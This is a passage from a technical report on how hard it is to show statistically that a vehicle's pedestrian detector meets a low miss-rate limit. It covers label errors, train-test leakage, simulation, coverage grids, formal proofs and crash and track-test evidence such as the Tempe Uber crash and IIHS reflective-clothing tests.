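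In one example, the average share of wrong detections rose from 9% in clear weather to 17% in rain. The uncertainty measure separated right from wrong detections slightly better in rain, with its score on the usual metric, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rising from 0.844 to 0.856. A developer who checked only that score would have missed the problem, which came partly from the larger share of wrong detections.

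Some thresholds met the 1% limit after a move, but they did so by rejecting at least 71% of correct detections. A threshold can meet the limit by rejecting nearly everything, because a frame with no accepted detections counts as error-free. Patel and Jung therefore call for a second target that limits missed objects, which developers could test in the same way.

Frames from the same recording are not independent, so each continuous recording should count as one case. When Patel and Jung counted this way, only five of the 240 outcomes were conclusive. All five were at the 10% limit, and the target held in each. At the 1% limit, the method needs at least 299 recordings without a wrong accepted detection to choose a threshold, and another 368 to test it in a new condition. The nuScenes validation set has only 150 recordings, 24 of them in daytime rain, and the KITTI validation set has 45.

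The failures in rain and at long range are therefore only suggestive. The rain recordings also differ from the others in location and traffic, and the nuScenes detector was weak, matching only 40% of the labelled cars. The study's firmest result is that two of the most widely used driving data sets are too small for this method to show that even a 1% limit is met. For a limit of one in 10,000, the method would need about 30,000 independent recordings to choose a threshold and 37,000 to test it in each new condition.

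If a threshold fails in rain, developers can set a separate threshold for rain, but the vehicle then needs a reliable way to detect rain. They can instead use one threshold that passes in all conditions, but it will reject more correct detections in easy conditions. They can also exclude rain from the operating domain.

### Missing and wrong labels

A test can't count a detector's failure to find a person if the labels also omit that person. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled four public data sets, with at least 11 people judging each object. Experts then searched samples of the images for visible objects without a label. The original labels lacked 11.1% of the objects in Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, and 41.5% of those in KITTI.

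The KITTI figure is so high partly because it includes areas that the data set's creators deliberately left unlabelled. A stricter count covers only objects at least 40 pixels high whose type the annotators clearly agreed on. By that count, the missing objects amounted to 3.6% of the original number of labels in Cityscapes and 2.4% in KITTI. Even after relabelling, 3.8% of all visible objects in Cityscapes and 11.6% in KITTI still had no label.

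*From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025) found that at least 18% of KITTI's pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate. Such errors can make a detector look worse than it is. *AutoVDC* (2025) reports 39 wrong labels in a KITTI test set, including boxes around objects almost completely hidden from the camera.

Kläs and colleagues include label errors in the calculation by assuming the worst case, in which every wrong label hides a dangerous miss:

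true miss rate ≤ miss rate in the test + label error rate

For the stop-sign detector, a label error rate of 0.1% cuts the permitted misses in 100,000 images from 148 to 63. For the example camera, the same label error rate is ten times the permitted miss rate, so no test could support the claim, however many encounters it included.

The camera will detect some of the people whom the annotators overlooked, so its miss rate should be below the worst case. But if one person in 1,000 is missing from the labels and the camera misses only a tenth of those people, the misses that the test does not count alone reach one in 10,000. The share could well be higher than a tenth, because people who are hard for annotators to see are often hard for a detector to see too.

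To support the claim, testers could allow half the permitted rate for label errors and half for recorded misses. They would then need about 59,900 encounters without a recorded miss to show a recorded miss rate of at most one in 20,000. They would also have to check the labels for as many encounters against a more reliable record and find no errors. With 95% confidence in each result, the combined claim would have only 90%.

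Careful labelling takes a lot of work. In the 2025 audit, annotators averaged 104 seconds finding and drawing each box and 125 seconds confirming what it contained. At that rate, labelling one person in one image from each of 59,900 encounters would take about 3,800 hours. *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024) reports that labelling all of nuScenes took about 7,937 hours and cost 100,000 dollars.

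Software can point annotators to likely label errors, but the tools in the 2025 audit missed up to 66% of them. These tools start from the output of other detectors, so they help least with people whom detectors tend to miss. Testers can avoid most label errors by staging encounters on a test track, where they know who is present, but staged encounters are less likely to match the operational profile.

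### Test images that influenced development

A detector can also score well because it was trained on the test images or very similar ones. Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2024) deliberately copied test images into the training data in a study at Volvo Cars, *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software*. Copying 10% of them raised recall on the test set from 0.469 to 0.563, and copying all of them raised it to 0.800. The detector's performance on the road would not have improved by as much.

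Developers can find near-identical images with software, but a model can also memorise places from images taken on different days. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found that 89.6% of the test scenes in NAVSIM, a standard benchmark for driving software, were within 4 metres of a training scene. Some models trained on the standard data predicted roads outside the camera's view almost as accurately as roads within it.

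To measure the effect of overlap between training and test areas, Poh and colleagues trained the same models on the standard data and on a version that kept the areas apart. They then tested the models on 7,941 scenes that were in neither training set. Models that use cameras or lidar scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower, out of 100, when their training data excluded the test areas. A model without sensors, which can't recognise a place, scored only 1.5 points lower. For one of the models, the gap was 6.9 points where a drive in the standard training data had passed the same spot and 0.7 points elsewhere.

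Those scores measure planned driving rather than detection. For detection, Poh and colleagues report that one model's mean average precision on nuScenes fell from 0.418 to 0.328 when the training and test scenes came from separate areas. The two figures come from different test scenes, so some of the fall may have other causes.

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) recommends separating training and test data by both place and time. Developers then have to leave all images from the test areas out of training, or collect data somewhere new. Separation by place isn't always necessary. For a shuttle that will only drive one route, training on that route is realistic, and testing there on later days would be fair.

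Even when no test image enters the training data, developers can fit a model to the test set by trying many versions and keeping the one that scores best. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) compares choosing models' settings on the test set with choosing them on separate validation data, using 36,000 trained image and language models. Using the test set inflated the scores, but often only slightly, and hardly changed the ranking of the models.

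When researchers collected new test images for two well-known image benchmarks, accuracy fell by 3% to 15%. Fregonara and colleagues report that most of this fall came from differences between the old and new images rather than from years of reusing the old ones. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes similar findings from Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, where rankings on public test data were a good guide to rankings on hidden data.

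This evidence is less reassuring for a safety claim, which depends on an absolute miss rate rather than a ranking. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of the example camera to the zero-miss test, each with a miss rate exactly at the limit. Each version has a 5% chance of passing. If their results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be 64%.

Retesting new versions after each failure gives an inadequate detector more chances to pass by luck. Testers can correct for this by planning for 20 attempts from the start and setting each test so that a detector with the highest allowed miss rate has only a 0.25% chance of passing. Each attempt then requires about 59,900 encounters without a miss, twice as many as if only one attempt were planned. The correction works if testers tell the developer only that a version failed. If they also reveal which people it missed, the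 developer can train the next version on those cases, and the old test set no longer gives a fair result.

*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) reports that when feedback covers a few fixed criteria, the size of test set needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. With more criteria, it can grow with the square root of that number. Separate results for rain, night and children would help developers find weaknesses, but could make the test set unreliable after fewer submissions. Testers would then need new encounters, which for the example camera means another six months of driving with 20 cars.

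## Can simulation, coverage measures or formal proof fill the gap?

Developers who can't do another six months of driving can instead test the camera in simulation, check that their tests include every situation on a list, or try to prove mathematically that the model behaves correctly. Each method establishes something useful, but leaves a question that developers can answer only with data from real encounters.

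### Virtual, track and road tests

Bloomfield and colleagues compare four kinds of test, which differ in how much of the test is real:

| Test | What is real | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual | Nothing | Cheap, repeatable, can include crashes | Images and timing may not match a real sensor's |
| Hardware in the loop | The computer that runs the model | Repeatable, uses the real processor | Some of the input is still artificial |
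| Test track | The whole vehicle and its surroundings | Real input, low risk to the public | Less control, much harder to repeat |
| Public road | Everything | Real input, with events nobody planned | No control, more risk, hard to trace faults |

Only road tests can sample the operational profile directly, because testers choose the situations in the other three. But a simulator can repeat a situation, such as a child stepping out from behind a parked van, 10,000 times without endangering anyone.

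Simulated images also come with exact labels. Daedalean and FAA's *VLS Project Report* describes a camera system for landing aircraft, which the Swiss company Daedalean developed and tested with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Trained staff needed about 20 seconds to label each real image, or about 1,100 hours for all 200,000. Software labelled 30,000 synthetic images.

A model may respond differently to simulated images than to real ones. Bloomfield and colleagues mention simulators with blocky, low-resolution objects and pedestrians who move unrealistically fast. Daedalean's results give some idea of the size of the problem. The table shows how far its runway-detecting neural network was off in locating the near end of the runway, at one point during training. The last column gives the share of errors that were within one standard deviation, as estimated by the network itself.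 That share should be about 68%.

| Images | Median error (pixels) | Error exceeded in 5% of images (pixels) | Within own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.8 | 7.1 | 87% |
| Real, from landings used in training | 1.6 | 18.3 | 76% |
| Real, new landings at Buochs | 1.1 | 31.9 | 80% |
| Real, new landings in Florida | 1.8 | 12.9 | 63% |
| Real, new landings at Brno | 5.8 | 51.6 | 28% |
| Real, runways not used in training | 17.3 | 312.5 | 27% |

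On new runways, the 95th-percentile error was 44 times as large as on synthetic images, and the network was far too confident. Most of that gap probably comes from the runways being new, not from unrealistic synthetic images. Daedalean picked the synthetic test images at random from the same collection as the synthetic training images, so the network had probably trained on the same simulated runways. Real images picked in the same way give a fairer comparison, and errors on them were two to three times as large as on synthetic images. Some of that difference may come from mistakes in human labelling.

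These are position errors, summarised over whole sets of images, so they don't show whether the same situations cause trouble in simulation and in the air. To find out, testers could rebuild recorded encounters in the simulator and compare the results in pairs. For the example camera,

P(real miss) ≤ P(simulated miss) + P(real miss, but simulated detection)

Simulation can easily make the first term as small as the camera allows, but the second term requires real encounters. If testers allot half the permitted miss rate to each term, they need about 59,900 pairs, with none in which the camera misses the real person but detects the simulated one. That is twice as many real encounters as the ordinary test requires, and testers with that many recordings could test the camera on them directly, without simulation.

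Simulation is therefore much better at finding failures than at showing that they are rare. If the camera misses a simulated person with an umbrella, testers can recreate the scene on a track and see whether the camera also misses a real person.

### Importance sampling

Testers in a simulator or on a track can also use importance sampling, in which they concentrate on difficult situations and correct for this by weighting each miss:

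estimated miss rate = (1/N) · Σ m(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ) ÷ Q(xᵢ)

N is the number of test encounters, and m(xᵢ) is 1 if the camera misses the person in encounter i and 0 otherwise. P is how often that kind of encounter occurs in service, and Q is how often it occurs in the test.

Suppose rain at dusk makes up 1% of encounters in service, and testers stage 10,000 encounters, half of them in rain at dusk. Each miss in rain at dusk has a weight of 0.01 ÷ 0.5, or 0.02, and each miss in other conditions has a weight of 0.99 ÷ 0.5, or 1.98. If the camera misses 25 people in rain at dusk and nobody else, the estimated miss rate is 25 × 0.02 ÷ 10,000, or one in 20,000. An ordinary sample of 10,000 encounters would include only about 100 in rain at dusk, and the camera would have a 61% chance of detecting everyone in them.

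The estimate is half the permitted rate, but it doesn't show that the camera meets its limit. The test included only 5,000 encounters in other conditions, and a single miss there would have raised the estimate to about one in 4,000. With no misses in 5,000 encounters, testers can be 95% confident only that the miss rate in those conditions is below about one in 1,670. To be equally confident that it is below one in 20,000, they would need about 59,900 encounters with no misses.

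The result also depends on how common rain at dusk is. In a city where it makes up 3% of encounters instead of 1%, the same 25 misses give an estimate of one in 6,700, which is over the limit. Importance sampling saves a lot of testing only if testers already have good reason to think that nearly all misses happen in situations they can name, and know how common those situations are.

### Situation coverage

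Situation coverage is the share of listed situations that the tests include. To build the list, engineers choose the factors that matter, divide each into a few states, and make a grid with one cell for every combination.

*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) uses such grids to write requirements for a car's camera. It lists 22 factors that can degrade the image, in five groups: manufacturing differences, ageing, use, environment, and interactions with the rest of the car. The group for use has six factors, including lens scratches and a misplaced sensor. The states of these six factors could combine in 144 ways, which the engineers reduce to 108 by removing combinations that make no sense.

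The other four grids have 72, 36, 12 and 24 cells, which brings the total to 252. Each cell becomes a requirement. For example, the detector must identify pedestrians at a crossing 50 metres ahead when the lens is slightly scratched and everything else is normal. The grids organise the requirements clearly, and testers can see from the empty cells where they have no evidence.

Shahbeigi and colleagues proposed a method but did not test a detector with it. Suppose testers ran the example camera once in each of the 252 cells and it detected the person every time. Coverage would be 100%, but a camera that missed one person in 1,000 in every cell (ten times the permitted rate) would have a 78% chance of the same result. Even a camera that missed one person in 100 would have an 8% chance.

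One test would be enough for a cell if all the cases in it were equivalent, as legs in corduroy nearly are to an ultrasonic sensor. But the cell for a slightly scratched lens includes everyone who could appear in front of the camera, even people behind low umbrellas. Showing a miss rate of one in 10,000 in each cell would take about 7.5 million encounters in total. To get one overall miss rate from fewer tests, engineers would need to know how often each cell's conditions occur in service, which the grid doesn't include.

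Each grid also covers only one of the five groups, so no cell combines, for example, a scratched lens with low light. Combining all five grids would produce about 81 million cells, and Shahbeigi and colleagues leave choosing the most critical ones to future work.

Coverage also depends on where engineers set the boundaries between states. In the 2025 study, one suggested definition of a "high" level of lens scratches is a level that impairs object detection. Engineers can't apply that definition until they have tested the detector, and a requirement that the detector work normally at that level would contradict the definition.

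In *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), a study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), analysts divided 94 million records from a collision-avoidance data set into four bands by the distance between aircraft. The band they had called "safe" held 95% of the records, and the band for average risk held none. They concluded that they had chosen the bands badly and that air traffic experts should choose them.

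### What a robustness proof covers

A formal proof can cover every input in a defined set without any sampling. For an image model, the usual set is one image and everything very close to it. The proof establishes that

f(x) = y for every x such that |xⱼ − x⁰ⱼ| ≤ ε for all j

Here x⁰ is the original image, y is its correct label, f is the model, and ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel value xⱼ. For a detector, the equivalent claim would be that in every such image, at least one box on the person scores above the confidence threshold.

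Within its small region, this is a much stronger result than any test could give. An image the size of SMIRK's has 360,960 pixels, and the proof covers every combination of small changes to them. But the label y has to be correct. Dong and colleagues point out that a classifier that outputs "dog" for every image is perfectly robust. Similarly, a detector could be robust around an image while missing a person in that image and in every image near it.

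EASA's study describes two main ways to build such proofs. In one, a solver turns every calculation in the network into a constraint and searches for an image that would break the claim. In many networks, each unit outputs zero if its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged. With two cases per unit, a network of 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Solvers can rule out most of these without checking them one by one, but the work still grows quickly with network size.

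Abstract interpretation is faster but less precise because it tracks only the range of values each unit could take. If a pixel value can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and the network subtracts the value from itself, the answer is always zero, but a method that tracks only ranges gives −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors can build up from layer to layer until the ranges are too wide to prove anything, even if the network is robust.

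EASA concludes that most proofs are still local, except for some models with few inputs. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, takes only a few inputs, such as distances, angles and speeds. For images, Dong and colleagues studied regions with ε between 0.06 and 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and note that formal methods can normally prove only smaller regions. The lowest value, 0.06, was for images from a simulated underwater robot and corresponds to about 15 of the 255 brightness levels in an ordinary image.

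Glare changes pixels by much more than that. A low sun can raise a dark patch of road from level 60 to level 255. A small change in posture can also fall outside the region. If a dark sleeve at level 30 moves by one pixel in front of a pale wall at level 220, the pixels along its edge change by 190 levels, although a person would hardly notice the movement.

Engineers can also define the region by a change to the whole image, such as multiplying its brightness by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3, and try to prove that the detector finds the person throughout that range. This works for any change they can write as a formula, but they have no formula for all the ways a person can stand, dress or carry a mattress. The same gap in the specification makes the camera hard to test.

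### Combining small regions with an operational profile

Even thousands of local proofs don't give a failure rate, because they cover only the regions around thousands of images. Dong and colleagues' method for getting an overall rate starts by dividing all possible inputs into small cells:

P(error) = Σ Opᵢ · λᵢ

Opᵢ is the probability that an input in service falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the share of that cell that the model gets wrong. Each cell must be small enough that all its inputs have the same correct label.

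In the simplest example, a model sorts points in a square into two classes, and a grid divides the square into 62,500 cells. The model's average error rate across the cells is 0.30%. Weighting the cells by the operational profile raises this to 0.49%, because the model makes most of its mistakes near the boundary between the classes, where points are also common. The upper confidence limit is barely higher, at 0.490%.

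But the model got 1.8% of ordinary test points wrong, nearly four times the upper limit. In a second example with sparser data, it got 8.0% wrong, against an upper limit of 0.83%. If the test points follow the operational profile, the test error estimates the same quantity as the method does, and the method's figure is too low. Dong and colleagues instead interpret such a gap as a sign that the model is robust.

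One likely reason is how the method treats cells that contain no data. These cells have no labels, so the method takes the model's most common answer in each cell as correct. If the model gives the same wrong answer throughout a cell, the method records no errors. For a camera, that would hide the most dangerous kind of blind spot, where it misses a certain kind of person every time.

For images, there are far too many cells to check them all. Dong and colleagues instead use software to compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers, estimate the operational profile from those, and examine a random sample of regions around images they already have.

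Errors within a region may be extremely rare, so λᵢ is estimated using multilevel splitting. This method keeps the 10% of random samples that come closest to causing an error, generates new samples near them, and repeats. With 1,000 samples a round, six rounds can reach errors that affect one in a million samples, using about 6,000 samples instead of several million.

Formal proofs could in principle replace this sampling. If a proof covers only part of a region, Dong and colleagues suggest giving credit for the share it covers. With images, that share is usually close to zero, so in practice a proof has to cover the whole region to earn meaningful credit. For example, a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If the proof covers 99% of the region's width for each value, it covers 0.99³⁰⁷² of the volume, or about four parts in 100 trillion.

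Making a model more robust can make it a worse detector. When Dong and colleagues trained a traffic-sign detector for a wheeled robot on deliberately disturbed images, its mean average precision fell from 0.98 to about 0.81. They warn that a loss this large can outweigh the gain in robustness.

### Perception contracts

A perception contract avoids having to describe images. It specifies which sensor outputs are acceptable in each state of the world, such as each possible distance to the car in front. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it by two conditions:

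- **Conformance:** h(x, e) is in M(x)
- **Correctness:** f(x, g(y)) is in R for every y in M(x)

Here x is any state in R, a set of safe states, and e is the environment, such as the weather. M(x) is the set of outputs the contract allows in state x, and h(x, e) is the output the sensor produces. The controller g turns an output y into an action, and f gives the next state. Together, the two conditions guarantee that a vehicle that starts in a safe state stays in one.

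A contract could require the example camera to report anyone in the vehicle's path before they are 22 metres away. Feifel and colleagues' braking calculation shows that a car at 30 km/h can then stop in time, even on a slippery road. Engineers can prove this with ordinary physics, but they have to check with data whether the camera keeps to the contract. For a limit of one in 10,000, that takes the same 29,956 encounters as before. The contract's main benefit is to define precisely which misses are dangerous.

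Miao and colleagues use contracts in reverse while the vehicle is driving. Their software estimates which states could have produced the sensor's output, and the controller acts on the most dangerous of them. They tested this in 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios, in different weather, where the original system had behaved unsafely. The correction prevented the safety violation in 33 of them (73%), and journeys in the corrected scenarios took 2.8% longer on average.

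They attribute the other 12 failures to breaches of conformance. They had learned the relation between outputs and states from data, and in those scenarios the estimated set did not always contain the true state. So the safety of even a worst-case controller is limited by the data used to define the worst case.

A contract may also stop holding when the surroundings change. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, point out that earlier work on contracts had not examined this. They model the whole system, using a range for each probability of a sensor error, and calculate an upper limit on the chance of an unsafe run. They then collect data in the new environment and calculate the probability that the sensor's error rates there fall within the model's ranges.

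The second figure can easily matter far more than the first. Suppose the model limits the chance of an unsafe run to one in 10,000, and there is a 95% probability that the model fits the new city. In the worst case, every run is unsafe if the model doesn't fit, so the overall chance of an unsafe run could be just over 5%. To guarantee one in 10,000 overall, engineers would have to be more than 99.99% sure that the model fits.

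Peper and colleagues tested the method on two simple problems, a synthetic route-following task and a simulated car that must climb a hill. In the second, a vision model estimates only the car's position along a line. Detecting people in a street is a much larger problem, and checking the model there would still require recordings with reliable ground truth.

### Generalisation bounds

Learning theory offers another kind of proof, which concerns a model's average error instead of its behaviour near one image. A generalisation bound limits how much worse a model can be on new data than on the data used to measure it. With probability at least 1 − δ,

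true error ≤ measured error + gap

The gap shrinks as the number of examples n grows, and widens with the model's capacity, which is a measure of how many different patterns it could fit. EASA's study reviews several measures of capacity. One of them is

C = (1/m²) · Π 4‖Wᵢ‖²

where the product runs over the layers of the network, ‖Wᵢ‖ is the overall size of the weights in layer i, and m is the smallest margin by which the model gets its training examples right. Capacity is roughly the number of examples needed to ensure that the model generalises. With 20 layers, weights of size 3 in each and a margin of 1, it is 36²⁰, or about 10³¹ examples.

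A simpler bound uses only the number K of different models that training could have produced:

gap = √[(ln K + ln(1/δ)) ÷ 2n]

If each of the 7.5 million or so parameters in SMIRK's pedestrian detector takes up 32 bits, K is 2 to the power of 240 million, and ln K is about 166 million. With 200,000 independent training images, about as many real images as Daedalean had, the gap is about 20, or 2,000 percentage points. An error rate can't exceed 100%, so the bound provides no useful guarantee. Reducing the gap to one in 10,000 would take about 8 × 10¹⁵ images.

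The bound is so loose because it has to hold for every model the training could have produced, including very bad ones. EASA's study describes experiments in which researchers gave training images random labels, and the networks still learned every label. Such a network makes no errors on its training data but can only guess on new images. A bound based only on network size is the same for this network as for one of the same size that has learned something useful.

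Developers can avoid this by measuring the error on separate test images. K is then 1, and the gap falls to 0.27% with 200,000 independent images and 95% confidence. That is meaningful, but still 27 times the example camera's limit. If the camera missed nobody in those images, the zero-miss calculation would give a much lower limit, about one in 67,000 per image. The general bound is weaker because it must hold for any error rate, while the zero-miss calculation uses the fact that there were no misses.

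More refined bounds can do better for small models. When EASA's contractors applied several of these bounds to aviation systems, they got precise results for moderately sized networks but inconclusive ones for deep networks. They also warn that some capacity measures based on the size of the weights are higher for models that generalise better, when they should be lower.

Even a tight bound would apply only to inputs like those used in development. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, call this similarity essential for guaranteeing performance on unseen data.

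## Which failures are hard to find before deployment?

Developers can't test a camera on situations that nobody has collected, staged or thought of. They may have no images of an unusual appearance, or may never have tried two ordinary conditions together. Visibility may get worse so gradually that no test captures the point where detection fails. Good results for most people can hide poor results for a small group, and someone may try to deceive the model. Accident reports and track tests document such failures, but only some of these reports and tests show whether the fault lay in detection or in the software that acts on the detector's output.

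### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test vehicle operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the vehicle's logs to reconstruct how the software had classified her:

| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
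|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, alternating | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the vehicle's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the vehicle's lane |

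The sensors detected her early enough for the vehicle to stop. It was 74 metres away and travelling at 20 metres per second 3.9 seconds before impact. It needed about 42 metres to stop within the software's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake. The system reported no sensor faults during the trip.

The software kept changing its label for the woman and never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, it also discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not predict her path across the road.

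The system's planning also failed. When the software predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had designed this delay to prevent hard braking for false alarms. By then the software could no longer avoid a collision, and its design did not allow hard braking just to reduce the impact. The vehicle hit her at about 39 mph. The human operator, whose job was to intervene, had been streaming a television show. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor.

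Testers would have counted this encounter as a success if they had scored only whether the sensors reported an object in the right place. For the example camera, testers would also need to check that the reports were consistent enough for the rest of the system to predict the person's path.

WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Testers working from that design would have had little reason to stage an encounter with a jaywalker, and ordinary driving would rarely have produced one there. In 24 hours, the city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists near the crash site, on a road that carried about 16,800 vehicles a day in the SUV's direction.

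According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before impact. This is weak evidence that the software would detect other pedestrians in time, because Uber revised it after studying this crash.

### Reflective strips

In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested how three 2023 SUVs responded to unfamiliar clothing. They work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. Each car drove at 40 km/h in the dark towards an adult mannequin crossing its path. The mannequin wore black, white, black with a reflective running jacket, or black with reflective strips on its limbs and joints.

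The researchers tested every outfit at three levels of crosswalk lighting, with the mannequin starting from either side of the road. They ran up to three trials of each combination, stopping early if the car clearly responded or clearly did not, for a total of 167 trials. The Subaru Forester avoided the mannequin in all but one of its 53 trials. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average reduction in speed for the other two cars with their headlights dipped:

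| Car and lighting | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V, unlit | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5, unlit | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |

Neither car slowed for the mannequin wearing reflective strips. The Honda had earned an "advanced" rating in the institute's regular night test, in which the mannequins wear black shirts and blue trousers. Kidd and Spivey warn that standard mannequins may encourage manufacturers to design their systems too narrowly.

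The strips help human drivers because they outline a moving body. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the cars' software may have treated the strips as separate shapes instead of a whole person, but the cause is unknown. The training data may have included too few people wearing strips, though outsiders can't check this. The published results cover braking and collisions, not what the software detected, so the failure could also have come after detection. Road workers usually wear strips on bright fabric, which may be easier to detect than strips on black.

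### Ordinary conditions in combination

The Mazda's results also show how hard it is to predict the combined effect of two changes from their separate effects. With the mannequin in black, lighting the crosswalk to 20 lux raised the speed reduction from 30% to 84%. On the unlit road, changing the clothes from black to white raised it from 30% to 38%. With both changes, the speed reduction was only 32%, though testers who had tried each change alone would have expected more than 84%. Each figure averages at most six trials, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 84% and 32% is large.

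Varying one factor at a time would cover only six of the 12 combinations of clothing and lighting in the table. With ten factors of three states each, it would cover 21 of the 59,049 combinations.

The combination of flashing emergency lights and darkness may also be dangerous. *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) reports 16 documented incidents in which Teslas using the Autopilot driver-assistance system hit parked emergency vehicles. Driver distraction was a primary cause, but Feldman and colleagues asked whether the lights could also affect detection.

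Researchers fitted red and blue flashing lights to a parked Honda Civic and filmed it with the front camera of a Tesla Model 3, for 15 seconds with the lights off and 15 seconds with them on. They ran four publicly available detectors on every frame. With the lights off, the detectors' confidence scores for the car stayed above 0.9. With the lights on, the scores rose and fell, and for three of the detectors they dropped below 0.4. SMIRK would discard detections with scores that low, because its threshold is 0.448. The effect was mainly a problem in the dark, so a daytime test of the same car and lights could easily miss it.

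The video shows only one parked car, but Feldman and colleagues also tested footage from six other driver-assistance cameras and found that the effect was not specific to one camera. They had no access to Tesla's detector, so the experiment can't establish what caused the crashes.

Feldman and colleagues report that adding tracking software did not solve the problem, though a brief drop in confidence may be harmless if the detector finds the car again between flashes. Existing software for removing glare improved the usual measures of picture quality without significantly improving detection, so a developer who checked only the pictures could wrongly conclude that the problem was fixed.

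### Low sun, fog and dirt

A detector's confidence may decline gradually as its lens gets dirty over weeks or as the sun drops into the camera's view over several minutes, but the fixed threshold turns this decline into a sudden failure. Suppose haze lowers the score of every person by 0.1. With a threshold of 0.448, someone who scored 0.90 in clear air is still detected at 0.80, while someone who scored 0.50 is missed. Tests with a clean lens in clear air would record a correct detection for both people.

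The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has investigated failures of this kind in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) identifies nine incidents, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust or fog. FSD includes software that should detect when poor visibility is degrading the camera images and warn the driver. In the crashes the agency reviewed, this software failed to detect the poor visibility or gave no warning until immediately before the crash.

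Tesla's records showed additional crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla introduced the visibility check in mid-2021, when it began phasing out radar. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine incidents. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded its investigation to an engineering analysis, which typically precedes a recall. The investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

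Calculating a miss rate from nine incidents would require knowing how many vehicles FSD detected correctly in similar conditions. NHTSA also believes that limitations in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting of crashes.

### Road workers and other small groups

An average can hide poor detection of a group that makes up a small share of encounters. The American Automobile Association (AAA) tested four cars from the 2024 and 2025 model years with a mannequin in ordinary clothes and in the high-visibility shirt and trousers that road workers wear. Each car approached at 40 km/h and made five runs in each outfit. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) gives the number of night runs in which the car avoided the mannequin:

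| Car | Ordinary clothes | High-visibility clothes |
|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| All four | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

The Accord braked in three of the five runs with ordinary clothes but neither braked nor gave a warning in any of the five with high-visibility clothes, although the totals suggest that high-visibility clothing makes little difference. In daylight, the Accord avoided the mannequin every time in both outfits.

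The Accord braked in three of the ten night runs, all with ordinary clothes, but there were only five runs with each type of clothing. If clothing made no difference, there would still be a 1 in 12 chance that all three were runs with ordinary clothes. The result is more convincing alongside the IIHS tests, in which another Honda failed to respond to reflective clothing.

The warnings also help to distinguish detection failures from planning failures. In daylight, the Tesla warned of a collision in all five runs with ordinary clothes but never braked automatically, and it hit the mannequin twice. It must have detected something to warn of a collision, so the failure probably came after detection. When the Accord gave no warning, a detection failure was more likely, although the test can't prove it.

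The example camera could meet its overall limit while failing a small group badly. If road workers make up 1% of encounters and the camera misses one in 200 of them, but only one in 20,000 other people, its overall miss rate is just under one in 10,000.

To show that the camera meets the limit for road workers too, testers would need 29,956 encounters with road workers and no misses. In ordinary traffic, the fleet of 20 cars would have to drive for roughly 50 years and record about 3 million encounters in total to collect that many, so testers would have to seek out road workers or stage the encounters. The same is true for wheelchair users, small children or any other group that makes up 1% of encounters.

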